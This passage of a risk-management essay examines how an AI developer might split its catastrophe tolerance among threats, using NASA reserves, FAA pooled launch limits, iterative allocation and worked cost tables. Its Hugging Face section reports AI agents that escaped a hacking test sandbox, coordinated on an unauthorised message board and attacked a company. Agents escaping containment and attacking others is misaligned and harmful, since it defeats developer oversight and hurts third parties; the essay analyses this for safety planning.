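| 50% | 5 | 10 | 30 | 5 | 100 | 273.9 |
| 80% | 2 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 232.2 | 406.1 |
| 90% | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 332.2 | 506.1 |

Raising the reserve from zero to 20% takes 32.2 units of extra work, while raising it from 80% to 90% takes 100. The control team does 60% of the extra work at every reserve size because halving its risk takes the most work.

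The cost of a reserve hardly depends on which rule divides the remaining risk. A 20% reserve also adds 32.2 units under proportional shares. It adds 29.0 under equal shares, because the chemical team still has nothing to do. The cost depends much more on how fast costs rise with each halving of risk. If each halving costs twice as much as the last, a 20% reserve adds about 119 units and a 50% reserve about 476.

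Combining the same 20% reserve with a twofold margin for error on every listed threat would add 132.2 units under the original costs, because every team would have to halve its risk again.

### How NASA sizes its margins

The most developed method for choosing the size of the reserve comes from spaceflight. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (2016), Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett observe that space programs routinely hold reserves for cost, schedule and mass, but that safety policies for spacecraft, reactors and nuclear weapons have not required one for the calculated probability of an accident. Omitting that reserve amounts to assuming that the overlooked risks are small. The paper draws mostly on a chapter in volume 2 of the *NASA System Safety Handbook*, by Dezfuli, Benjamin and colleagues.

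The Space Shuttle is their main case. In 1982 a consultancy used engineering judgment to estimate the probability of losing the crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. A year later, an analysis that relied more on data put it at about 1 in 35. NASA's first in-house assessment, in 1995, put it at 1 in 131. After the loss of Columbia in 2003, analysts built a full model and calculated in hindsight the risk at each launch, which was about 1 in 12 for the first flight.

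Some early estimates were therefore much closer than others. The 1983 figure was too low by a factor of three, and the estimate based on judgment by a factor of at least 80.

To isolate the overlooked part of the risk, Benjamin and colleagues removed from the model what engineers had learned from the Challenger and Columbia accidents. Just before Challenger's last flight, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have predicted at the time. Both accidents came from dangers that engineers knew about but underestimated. The rubber seals in Challenger's booster could fail in the cold, and foam from Columbia's fuel tank could damage the orbiter. Most of that factor of five is therefore a margin for error in estimating known threats, rather than an allowance for missing ones.

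Nuclear power is a closer example of the problem of an incomplete list. A 1975 American study predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2012 there had been three worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. Benjamin and colleagues classify only one of the three, Fukushima, as a known risk. The 1975 study had not considered the poor control-room instruments that led to the accident at Three Mile Island, and analysts did not yet model the kind of operator errors made at Chernobyl. However, three accidents are too few for a precise estimate, and they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 12 times the predicted one. Chernobyl's reactor was also Soviet, whereas the study had estimated the risk for American reactors.

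Rockets fail more often and provide better data. In early flights of the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, built under extreme time pressure, the total risk was about ten times the known risk. For the American Atlas, it was about three times the known risk. Engineers developed Delta from an existing rocket whose weak parts they had replaced, and it had almost no overlooked risk at the start.

Benjamin and colleagues use cases like these to suggest ratios of overlooked risk to known risk. If the ratio is m, the known risks may use only T / (1 + m), so the reserve is m / (1 + m) of the total. The last two columns below apply these ratios to the worked example.

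| Ratio | Conditions, in brief | Reserve | Added effort units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with risk that has levelled off | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule | 50% | 100 |
| 2 | New technology and significant time pressure, but safety still ahead of cost and schedule | 67% | 158.5 |
| 4 | New technology and significant time pressure, with cost or schedule at least equal to safety | 80% | 232.2 |
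| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, safety well behind, technology far beyond past experience | 90% | 332.2 |

The conditions also include management style, because risks stay hidden when a hierarchy discourages people from reporting bad news. The ratio is typically four for a complex system with little or no operating history.

A frontier AI developer works with new technology under competitive pressure, so it would belong in the row for a ratio of 2 if it really put safety ahead of its schedule, and in a lower row if not. It can't simply copy the percentage, because Benjamin and colleagues restrict the ratios to systems whose known risk comes from a full assessment consistent with experience of similar systems, and no AI developer has such an assessment. This suggests the ratios are too low for AI. But they cover underestimated threats as well as missing ones, so a developer that already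 adds a margin for error to each threat would count part of the risk twice.

The figures are still useful for judging small reserves. A developer with a 20% reserve and no other margin would be more optimistic about a frontier model than Benjamin and colleagues are about a new rocket made from familiar parts.

### Leaving room for other sources

Drinking water regulators face a milder version of the same problem. People take in many contaminants from food and air as well as water, so the US Environmental Protection Agency normally allots water only part of the dose it considers safe. This part, called the relative source contribution, is 20% by default, which leaves 80% for everything else. With good data on the other sources, the agency can allot more to water, but generally no more than 80%.

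Under this rule, the limit is stricter when evidence is lacking, and evidence can relax it only up to a point. An AI developer could do the same by starting with a large reserve and reducing it only when it has evidence about what its list of threats leaves out, and never below perhaps 20%. The comparison is inexact because a regulator can fund a study to measure exposure from known sources such as food and air, but a developer can't measure threats that nobody has thought of.

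### The safety margin in the EU Code

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary code that providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from such models. Measure 4.1 of its safety chapter requires providers to include a safety margin when they decide whether each identified systemic risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable.

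The margin must be appropriate for the risk, but the Code does not specify its size. The margin must also account for potential limitations, changes and uncertainties in the sources of the risk, the risk assessment and the effectiveness of safeguards. For example, a model's capabilities may improve after the assessment, evaluators may fail to bring out everything the model can do, and users or the model might circumvent safeguards.

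All of this concerns risks the developer has already identified, so the margin mainly allows for error. The developer applies the margin to its criteria for each identified risk, and an unlisted threat has no such criteria. This is true even if, as a generous reader could argue, failing to list a threat is a limitation of the assessment and the overall risk includes whatever the list omits.

The Code deals with the unexpected mostly through testing. In an example framework based on it, METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists open-ended testing for unexpected behavior separately from safety margins. The testing might find a missing threat, but it doesn't set aside any of the acceptable risk for threats it misses.

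OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to meet the Code, shows how a developer may apply the margin. When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, it treats the model as having reached it. This is a sensible precaution against underestimating a listed threat, but the framework provides little protection against unlisted threats because it defines systemic risk as "foreseeable and material" risk of severe harm.

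Lists of threat pathways are probably less complete than they could be. Ziosi and colleagues write that methods for anticipating misuse of frontier models are still immature and that most organisations don't systematically list misuse scenarios. A developer that hasn't done this would learn more from drawing up a proper list than from debating whether the reserve should be 20% or 30%.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

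It can be hard to say whether a threat was on the list, as a case from July 2026 shows. OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack, according to METR's investigation as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI's report, quoted by CyberScoop, describes the attack as the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation.

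OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), then the company's main published list of threats, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and names five further areas for research. No entry describes coordinated action by many separate agents. The closest entry mentions a model "colluding with oversight models", meaning the models that are supposed to watch it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* adds harmful manipulation and loss of control, but it too describes what a single model might do.

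The frameworks did, however, cover most parts of the incident. The *Preparedness Framework* warns that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone for long periods could bypass the sandbox, the sealed environment in which it runs. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes "evading the controls of a model developer" under loss of control. The incident was therefore on the list if a category as broad as loss of control counts as one threat, but it was missing if a threat is a described route to a catastrophe, as defined at the start.

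Broad categories don't remove the need for a reserve. A team responsible for all loss-of-control risk still has to estimate the risk from pathways it hasn't identified, so the allowance for them moves into the team's estimate, where it is harder for an outsider to see.

The incident also led to a dispute, reported in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), about whether OpenAI had followed its own rules for listed threats. In February, OpenAI had argued that certain safeguards against misaligned models were required only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, which its model at the time had not demonstrated. The agents in July reportedly worked on their own for days, which would seem to meet that condition. If a developer doesn't apply the safeguards its list calls for, it is exceeding the share of risk assigned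 to a listed threat, and a reserve for unidentified pathways can't solve that problem.

So the July incident most resembles the foam strike on Columbia, because people had described the contributing factors but had not appreciated how they might combine. The harm was far below the threshold for a catastrophe, so the incident used up none of the tolerance, and a single case can't establish how large a reserve should be. But it does suggest that one of the best-resourced developers had a significant gap in its list of pathways.

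That gap has since narrowed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes tests in which teams of its strongest models try to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. The company is also rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### Does a reserve reduce any risk?

A critic could object that holding a reserve does not limit the actual risk from unidentified threats. Suppose a developer has a tolerance of 100 points and holds 20 in reserve. If known threats use 80 points and unidentified threats actually pose 50, the total is 130. The developer believes it has met its tolerance but has exceeded it by 30%.

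Without the reserve, the known threats would have used 100 points and the true total would have been 150. The reserve cut that total by 20 points by reducing the risk from known threats, but it left the risk from unidentified threats unchanged.

Safeguards may also reduce the risk from unidentified pathways if they are general enough. Benjamin and colleagues argue that engineers who fix one danger often protect against others. After the Columbia disaster, NASA began photographing the orbiter's surface in flight to look for foam damage, and the photographs could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. If general safeguards reduce unidentified risk in the same proportion as known risk, a 20% reserve also cuts the 50 points of unidentified risk to 40, and the true total is 120. A reserve of one third would then be enough to bring the total down to 100, and would take 58.5 units of effort. If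 the safeguards only work against the threats they were designed for, reaching 100 would require a reserve of 50 points and 100 units of effort.

A developer with a reserve should therefore prefer broad safeguards when choosing how to meet the tighter shares. Monitoring everything an agent does with its tools may catch behavior nobody predicted, while a filter that recognises questions about one pathogen won't. The cost-per-halving formula doesn't account for this difference, so under the cheapest split a team may choose the narrow filter because it is slightly cheaper.

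The other half of the objection, that nobody can check whether the reserve is large enough, is largely true. An auditor can check that the known risks fit within T − R, but can't compare R with the risk from unidentified pathways, because nobody has measured that risk. The best available evidence is indirect. A developer can record every serious incident and near miss, and note whether it had already listed the route. If half of them came by unlisted routes, a reserve of 10% would be difficult to defend, although routes to small incidents may differ from routes to catastrophes.

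Such a record depends on access. OpenAI asked the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research to analyze the July incident, but only for the week from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the behavior behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Those two months matter more than the attack itself for judging how complete a list of pathways is.

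Where a large margin is impractical, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests more frequent inspections and additional process controls, as in structural engineering. Its margin is the gap between what the present model can do and what a plausible dangerous version could do, rather than a reserve of acceptable risk. Developers would track the gap with easier tasks that indicate progress towards the dangerous ability. The gap offers some protection against unknown threats, because many of them will need abilities that today's model lacks, but it offers none if the model is already capable enough and only lacks the opportunity. Frequent inspection is useful in both cases.

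A reserve can't replace a search for missing threats, but that doesn't justify setting the reserve to zero. Doing so would mean estimating that unidentified pathways carry no risk, which is almost certainly a worse estimate than a nonzero one.

### Who may release the reserve, and when

If anyone can draw on the reserve in a busy month, it will soon be used up. The first volume of NASA's handbook calls the gap between the calculated risk and the maximum acceptable risk a "management reserve". The decision authority sets that maximum, not the engineers whose calculated risk has to stay within it. As the name suggests, the people who use the shares should not control the reserve.

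AI developers have not published any comparable rule. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. If the same procedure governed a reserve, the executives who set a launch date could also draw on the reserve to meet it. OpenAI's November post says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. A reserve would be safer if the committee had to approve every use of it in advance, with a written reason that outside assessors could read.

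The clearest reason to release part of the reserve is the discovery of a new threat. Suppose the developer in the example holds 20 points in reserve and then discovers that coordinated agents pose a risk of 60 points, and that each halving of this risk takes 20 units of effort. The committee could move 10 points from the reserve to the new threat. Reducing its risk from 60 points to 10 would take about 52 units, and the other four teams could carry on as before. With no reserve, the response requiring the least effort would be to cut every existing share by a sixth, which would take about 26 units of unplanned work from those teams, plus 37 for the new threat.

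The reserve would then be down to 10 points, and whether the developer should refill it depends on how it learned of the threat. If a long, systematic search found the threat, and further searching finds less and less, fewer threats probably remain. If the developer learned of it from an incident, its search missed this threat and may have missed others. It should then raise the reserve to at least 20 points, even though the other teams will have to do the extra work after all, on a planned schedule.

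A quiet period is a much weaker reason. To show with 95% confidence that the annual risk from unlisted threats is below 20 points, a developer would need about 15,000 years without such a catastrophe. Serious incidents are more common and therefore more informative, but even if 1 in 100 of them led to a catastrophe, the developer would need 150 years without a serious incident from an unlisted threat. Rocket engineers could learn faster because their rockets failed often. In the programs that Benjamin and colleagues studied, the probability of loss halved about every 40 flights as engineers corrected the faults that failures exposed.

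The committee should also refuse to release the reserve to a team that has exceeded its share for a listed threat. Releasing it would turn the reserve into a margin for error and leave nothing for threats missing from the list. The committee should not release the reserve to meet a launch deadline either, since a deadline doesn't change how many threats are missing.

A developer has to reconsider the reserve for each new model. NASA's guidelines allow a margin of zero only after at least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, and a developer that replaces its most capable model every few months will seldom have a system old enough to qualify. If the new model differs little from the old one, the developer could carry over some of what it learned from the old one. If the new model has abilities the old one lacked, the developer should restore the full reserve before training begins,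 while the teams still have time to meet the smaller shares this leaves them.

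## Moving allowance between threats under one total

A developer with a reserve has spare allowance to assign when it discovers a new threat. Allowance is also left over whenever a team gets its risk below its share, and the developer must then decide whether another team may use it.

With fixed shares, no other team may. Each team has to keep its residual risk within its own share, whatever the others achieve. With a pooled total, only the sum counts. If xᵢ is the residual risk from threat i, the two constraints are

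fixed shares: xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every threat

pooled total: x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ T − R.

Any set of risks that satisfies the fixed shares also satisfies the pooled total, so pooling never requires a developer to do more work. But it can leave the public with more risk, because teams may use allowance that fixed shares would have left unused.

### How the FAA pooled the risks of a rocket launch

American launch regulation has used both systems. The FAA limits the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public from a commercial launch. The three main hazards are falling debris, toxic gas, and blast waves that break windows far from the launch site.

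In 2000 the FAA proposed a limit of 30 expected casualties per million launches for all three hazards together. Commenters objected that this was too strict. The agency thought a combined limit "ideal" but had no launch data to justify a higher one, so in 2006 it gave each hazard its own limit of 30. This allowed a total of 90, three times the original proposal.

The FAA later explained the flaw in separate limits in a Federal Register proposal (2014). A rocket with 30 expected casualties per million launches from each of the three hazards, or 90 in total, could fly, but one with 31 from debris and none from the other two could not, although it was about a third as dangerous. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced the three limits with a single limit of 100 per million across all three hazards.

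The agency followed the US Air Force, which had adopted a combined limit of 100 in 2010 after more than 5,000 launches under the limit of 30. NASA made the same change that year. The launch record alone is weak support for the new figure, because even if all 5,000 launches had carried the full permitted risk of 90 per million, the expected number of casualties would have been 0.45, so a record without casualties was likely. The FAA told critics that it relied on the judgment of the two agencies, and on its legal duty to regulate only as far as necessary, rather than on a small number of successful flights.

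Separate limits had also led to many exceptions. In 2012 SpaceX planned a launch with an estimated 98 to 121 expected casualties per million launches from debris, fewer than 10 from toxic gas and almost none from blast. It needed a waiver because the debris risk exceeded the limit of 30 for that hazard. The FAA expected companies to need 38 more waivers between 2016 and 2025 for launches with totals between 90 and 149. It estimated that avoiding these waivers would save $8.3 million to $16.7 million, nearly all of it in time that engineers and officials would otherwise spend on paperwork. Each request took a company 1,717 to 2,443 hours to prepare.

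The estimate is uncertain, since the Federal Register proposal had put the saving at only $0.3 million to $1 million. Neither figure includes what companies might save by choosing cheaper safety measures, which is the main advantage of pooling for an AI developer.

Besides pooling, the FAA raised the total from 90 to 100 and began rounding the result to one significant digit. A launch with a total of 149 rounds down to 100 and passes, while one with 151 rounds up to 200 and fails. ACTA, a company that develops tools for analysing launch risk, objected that this put the limit 50% above Air Force and NASA practice. The FAA answered that nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough for the difference to matter. Even for the Delta II rocket, which had launched 227 times, valid methods gave failure probabilities from under 2% to over 4%.

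The FAA is right about the uncertainty, but that doesn't justify rounding in the launch company's favour. ACTA had suggested a limit of 90, which also has one significant digit and would have allowed totals up to 95 after rounding. The agency could have pooled the hazards without raising the total, and the rocket with 31 expected casualties from debris could still have flown.

### What stayed outside the pool

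The FAA kept a separate limit of 1 in a million per hazard on the risk to any one person. A launch can have a low total risk and still put one nearby household in considerable danger. Companies rarely had trouble with this limit. By 2014 the agency had received only one request to waive it and had refused, reasoning that a company can almost always reduce the risk to an individual by reasonable means.

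The rule in force in August 2026 is *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The collective limit for the general public is still 100 per million for the three hazards together. The individual limit now also covers all three together, so the most risk a launch may impose on one person has fallen from 3 in a million to 1 in a million. Companies must also protect against failures that would be unusually harmful, for example by being able to abort the flight. Any hazard other than the three needs separate approval.

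When the FAA pooled hazards, it also set separate limits for launch and reentry, which had previously shared one limit for debris. An operator decides whether to bring a spacecraft back only after the launch is over and the craft has passed a health check. By then the operator can no longer reduce the launch risk, so under a shared limit, the risk from launch would restrict the decision about reentry. The drawback of separate limits is that a mission with both phases may now use the limit of 100 per million twice.

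ACTA pointed out a gap between the two limits. If the health check fails and the spacecraft later falls to Earth out of control, its risk counts towards neither limit. The FAA agreed but said the law let it license only deliberate reentries. An AI developer that kept separate limits for internal use and public release would face a similar problem if thieves stole a model between those two stages. It would have to assign the stolen model's risk to one limit or the other, and divide its total tolerance between the two.

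A pool also needs a common unit. The FAA once doubted that it could add the hazards together, because debris, gas and blast injure people in different ways, but it solved this by counting every injury above the same level of severity. Cautious estimates can also contradict each other. An analyst might assume that people are indoors near glass when estimating blast injuries, and that some are outdoors when estimating harm from gas. Adding the results counts some of the same people as both indoors and outdoors. AI safety teams could make the same mistake if the biology team and the cyber team each assumed that every capable criminal group would devote itself to their threat. The error is on the safe side, but it distorts comparisons between the threats.

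### Iterative risk allocation

A pooled limit leaves open how to divide the total. Ono and Williams worked on this problem for robots and other vehicles in *Iterative Risk Allocation* (2008). Their vehicle has to plan a route while keeping the probability of breaking any of its constraints below a fixed total. A constraint might be to stay clear of a certain wall at a certain moment. The procedure has five steps:

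1. Divide the permitted probability equally among the constraints and find the cheapest plan that respects every share.
2. Find the constraints whose risk under this plan is below their share.
3. Take back a fixed fraction of what each of them leaves unused.
4. Divide the recovered amount equally among the constraints that use their whole share.
5. Find the cheapest plan again, and repeat until the cost stops falling.

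The cost can't rise from one round to the next, because no share falls below the risk that the current plan uses, so that plan remains available if no better one is found. The sum of the shares stays the same.

Ono and Williams report that their plans were much less overcautious than those from an older method that bounded all the uncertainty at once. Their procedure was much faster than a rival that simulated large numbers of random outcomes. These results support the procedure as a way of calculating shares, but they concern vehicles with well-understood random disturbances. They don't show that anyone can estimate the risks of an AI system well enough to use the procedure.

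### Moving points in the worked example

In the worked example, the procedure starts with equal shares of 25 points, which require 220 units of effort. Reassigning all 5 points that chemical misuse leaves unused gives the same division as Albert's method and reduces the effort to 211.6 units.

The procedure then stops before reaching the cheapest division, because no threat has any unused allowance left to move. When a vehicle changes course, its risk from many obstacles changes at once, which can free more allowance for the next round. The teams in the example work separately and each uses exactly its full share, so no more allowance is freed.

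To go further, the developer has to move points that a team is using. At equal shares of 25, raising the share for loss of control reduces effort by about 3.5 units per point, and lowering the share for biological misuse increases it by about 0.6. Moving allowance from biological misuse to loss of control therefore initially saves about 2.9 units per point. Moving a whole point saves 2.8 units, because the gap narrows as the shares change.

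The table continues from the first reassignment to the cheapest division, one transfer at a time. Entries are rounded.

| Step | Biological (points) | Cyber (points) | Control (points) | Chemical (points) | Cost (effort units) | Saving from this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 (20 used) | 220.0 | |
| Reassign the 5 unused points | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 20 | 211.6 | 8.4 |
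| Move 10 from biological to control | 16.7 | 26.7 | 36.7 | 20 | 190.8 | 20.8 |
| Move 10 from chemical to control | 16.7 | 26.7 | 46.7 | 10 | 180.0 | 10.9 |
| Move 6.7 each from biological and cyber to control | 10 | 20 | 60 | 10 | 173.9 | 6.1 |

The first two changes save 29.2 of the possible 46.1 units, and the last transfer moves the most points for the smallest saving. A developer that finds transfers hard to negotiate could stop after one or two.

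The first step raises the actual risk to the public from 95 points to 100, because the 5 unused points had been an accidental safety margin. The later transfers leave the total at 100.

A developer could also follow the FAA's example and limit any single threat inside the pool. If no threat may exceed 50 points, the division that needs the fewest units takes 176.8, only 2.9 more than with no limit. With a limit of 40 points, it takes 185.6. So a developer worried about concentrating its risk in loss of control can prevent the most extreme division with few extra units.

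### How transfers go wrong

A pool, unlike ALARP, lets a developer that reduces risk in one area take more risk in another. If the biology team finds a better filter and removes 10 points of risk, the developer may give its AI agents wider access to computer systems and add 10 points of loss-of-control risk, leaving the public no safer than before.

The transfer may also outlast the gain that justified it. If users find a way around the new filter six months later, the biological risk returns and the total is 10 points too high. The developer can withdraw the agents' wider access if it runs the model on its own servers, but if it used the 10 points to justify publishing the model's weights, it can't take them back. A cautious developer would therefore transfer only gains that have held up for some time, and use them only for decisions it can reverse.

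The other danger is that deadlines will drive transfers. Suppose that a month before a launch, the biology team has reached 15 points, the control team is still at 35, cyber misuse is at 25 and chemical misuse is at 20. The total is 95, so the launch can go ahead under a pooled limit of 100, while fixed shares of 25 would delay it. The transfer may look efficient only because the control work started late. If this happens at every launch, whichever threat is furthest behind will keep getting the largest allowance.

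Developers could guard against this by settling transfers well before the launch date or by leaving the cost of delay out of the comparison. The rule that a launch deadline does not justify releasing a reserve applies equally well to transfers.

One advantage of the FAA's old waivers was that a company that wanted to exceed a limit had to explain why in writing and get officials to agree. The pool removed the need for an explanation, at least for totals within the limit. An AI developer could keep that requirement with little effort by recording each transfer on a single page, stating the amount, the reason and who approved it.

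Past exceptions should also not become the ordinary limit. Blue Origin, a rocket company, asked the FAA for a limit of 1,000 per million because government ranges had sometimes allowed that much for reentries. The agency refused because it held that an ordinary limit should be stricter than what a regulator may accept in unusual circumstances.

### "Globally at least equivalent"

Transport authorities have a principle for judging such trades. A new system is "globally at least equivalent" if its total risk is no higher than that of the system it replaces, even if some individual risks are higher. French railways use a version called *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good").

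In the worked example, the principle is stricter than a pool when a developer's risk is below 100 points. A developer whose actual risk is 95 points could not reassign the 5 unused points, because the total would rise to 100. It could still move 10 points from biological misuse to loss of control. If it later reduced the total to 60 points, 60 would become the new standard, whereas a pool would let it return to 100. But the principle can't replace a ceiling, because if the old system posed 300 points of risk, the new one would be allowed to pose 300 as well.

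The best-known British test of offsetting one risk against another under a single total was the conversion of motorway hard shoulders, the emergency lanes at the roadside, into permanent traffic lanes. Highway officials accepted that drivers who broke down in a live lane would be in more danger, but argued that variable speed limits and closer monitoring would reduce other risks by at least as much. The House of Commons Transport Committee, in *All lane running* (2016), did not think the improvements justified the added danger. In 2023 the government cancelled plans for new motorways of this type, citing their cost and a lack of public confidence.

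The critics had a reasonable point even if the officials' arithmetic was correct. The extra risk fell on people stranded in a traffic lane, who could do little to protect themselves, while the benefits were spread thinly over everyone else. A total doesn't show how risk is distributed, which is why the FAA has a separate limit for individuals. The objection has less force when the AI catastrophes would endanger everyone equally than when allowance is moved from, say, biological misuse to attacks on one region's power grid.

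The motorway case also suggests that removing a visible protection can damage public trust. People may object to losing it even if they accept that the total risk has not risen. An AI developer that removed a well-known safeguard because an unrelated risk had fallen should expect the same reaction.

### Tracking how much of a budget is in use

A developer running a pool has to know the current risk from every threat, since one team's limit depends on what the others are using. Ziosi and colleagues note that established risk management methods have had only limited application to frontier AI so far. Banerjee and Raju propose *CENTRY* as an attempt to track the use of a risk budget continuously while an AI system operates.

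CENTRY divides the budget among datasets, hardware and models instead of threats. A monitoring program observes what the AI system receives and does, without access to its inner workings, and infers a risk rating between 0 and 1 for each component. If a rating exceeds a threshold, the program restricts that component, for instance by blocking a dataset, reducing computing power or switching off the model's ability to run code.

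The three limits add up to a total, but CENTRY doesn't pool them. In effect, it combines fixed shares with a continuous meter. Each component has to stay within its own limit, and the response for each depends only on its own rating, so spare allowance for hardware can't relax the limit on the model. Banerjee and Raju chose this design to keep the system easy to interpret.

Banerjee and Raju prove that, under certain assumptions, all three components will stay within their limits for a set number of time steps with at least a chosen probability. The proof involves a small division problem of its own. If the permitted probability of failure is δ and there are T time steps (here T is not the total tolerance), an equal split gives each component at each step

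δ / (3T).

Banerjee and Raju say that this split is simple but may not be efficient, and that a developer with better information could vary it. Iterative risk allocation would be one way to do so.

The theorem applies to a real AI system only if the system meets its assumptions, and Banerjee and Raju write that developers have to show this for each deployment. The restrictions must work, and the program must not underestimate the probability of a violation by more than a small margin. With a permitted failure probability of 1% over 100 steps, each component is allowed 1 in 30,000 per step, and the margin can be no larger than that. Even if a developer could observe violations directly, it would need about 90,000 independent observations with no violations to show with 95% confidence that the probability was below 1 in 30,000.

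## How wrong estimates and incentives affect each rule

A developer that divides its total tolerance has to estimate how large each risk is and, under some rules, how much effort it would take to reduce. Misjudging the effort wastes work, while misjudging the risks may lead the developer to exceed its total tolerance without knowing. The estimates often come from the safety teams, and a team can sometimes lighten its own work by exaggerating its estimates.

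### Errors in cost

Wrong cost estimates don't affect equal or proportional shares, since neither rule uses them, but they distort shares set to equalise marginal cost. An exact formula gives the size of this distortion if each successive halving of a threat's risk costs the same and no threat's share exceeds its baseline risk.

Let bᵢ* be the share that threat i would get with correct costs, and bᵢ the share it gets with wrong ones. The baselines cancel when we subtract the cost of the right division from the cost of the wrong one, which leaves

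extra cost = h₁ × log₂(b₁* / b₁) + … + hₙ × log₂(bₙ* / bₙ),

where hᵢ is the true cost per halving. Let H be the sum of these costs, and let pᵢ and qᵢ be the right and wrong shares as fractions of T − R. The right share is proportional to cost, so hᵢ = H × pᵢ and

extra cost = H × [p₁ × log₂(p₁ / q₁) + … + pₙ × log₂(pₙ / qₙ)].

The sum in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of fractions is from another. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. H is 100 in the worked example, so a divergence of 0.1 wastes 10 effort units.

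| What the developer believes | Biological (points) | Cyber (points) | Control (points) | Chemical (points) | Total cost (effort units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct costs | 10 | 20 | 60 | 10 | 173.9 |
| Control costs 30 per halving, not 60 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 42.9 | 14.3 | 182.4 |
| Control costs 20 per halving, not 60 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 195.3 |
| Control costs 180 per halving, not 60 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 81.8 | 4.5 | 192.5 |
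| Biological costs 60 and control 10 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 303.1 |

A threefold error in either direction about the effort needed to reduce loss-of-control risk adds about 20 units to the total effort. The division still takes less effort than equal shares, which take 220 units. Equal shares would take less effort only if the developer underestimated the effort for loss of control more than fivefold.

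Swapping the difficulty estimates for biological misuse and loss of control is far worse. The control team has to reach 10 points instead of 60, which takes 155.1 more units, while the biology team saves only 25.8. The total is 303.1, which is higher than under equal shares and even higher than the 284.8 under proportional shares. A developer therefore needs to know roughly which risks are hardest to reduce, but it can be quite wrong about how much harder they are.

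A developer that isn't sure which of the two costs is higher can average its estimated shares with equal shares. If the estimates are right, this gives loss of control 42.5 points and takes 184.2 units, 10.3 more than the minimum. If the developer has swapped the two costs, averaging takes 248.2 units, 54.9 fewer than following the estimates. Averaging is worth it if the chance of a swap is above about 16%, though above about 56% equal shares are better still.

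These figures assume that the developer never corrects its mistake. In practice, a control team that expected to halve its risk with 20 units but needed 60 would notice, and the developer could divide the tolerance again. Other teams could not recover the effort they had already put into meeting unnecessarily strict shares, but the public would keep the benefit.

### Errors in risk

A team gets no such warning when it underestimates a risk. Suppose each team in the example meets its share by its own estimate, but the true residual risk from one threat is three times the estimate. The table shows the true total risk, in points, for each threat the developer could have misjudged.

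| Threat with three times the estimated risk | Equal marginal cost | Equal shares | Proportional shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 120 | 145 | 211 |
| Cyber misuse | 140 | 145 | 156 |
| Loss of control | 220 | 145 | 128 |
| Chemical misuse | 120 | 135 | 106 |
| All four | 300 | 285 | 300 |

Each rule is most vulnerable to an error in the estimate for the threat to which it allots the most risk. That threat is loss of control under the split that equalises marginal cost, and biological misuse under proportional shares. Equal shares have the best worst case if only one estimate is wrong and the developer can't tell which.

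But if the least-effort split uses the same 220 effort units as equal shares, it lowers the estimated total to about 73 points, of which loss of control makes up 44. If the true risk from loss of control is three times the estimate, the total is 160 points, not 220. At that effort, equal shares are safer only if the true risk from loss of control is more than about 2.2 times the estimate.

Errors that large are plausible for loss of control. The cheapest split allots the most risk to the threat that is hardest to reduce, which may also be the hardest to measure. Both difficulties can have the same cause. A team that can't tell whether a safeguard works will struggle to estimate the remaining risk, and it will also waste effort on safeguards that don't work, so each halving of the risk will cost more.

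This gives some support to HSE's argument that a disproportion factor should rise with the risk, partly to compensate for imprecise estimates. ALARP with a rising factor gave loss of control 41.8 points and took 184.4 units. If the risk from loss of control is three times the estimate, the total risk is about 184 points instead of 220. Averaging with equal shares has almost the same effect on cost and risk.

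A developer can also allow for uncertainty in the estimate itself. Suppose the control team thinks its residual risk is equally likely to be 20, 60 or 180 points. The middle value is 60, but the team should compare the average, 86.7, with its share, because the average is its overall probability of a catastrophe. The team would need about half a halving more, at 32 effort units, to bring the average down to 60. Ziosi and colleagues write that frontier developers often leave out safety margins for this kind of uncertainty when they apply their thresholds.

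### How uncertain AI risk estimates are

SaferAI has made one of the first systematic attempts to put numbers on AI risk. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) model nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable institutions. They calculate the expected annual damage from each kind by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They first estimate these four factors for attackers without AI. Experts then judge how each factor would change if the attackers had a model that could solve a hacking task of a given difficulty.

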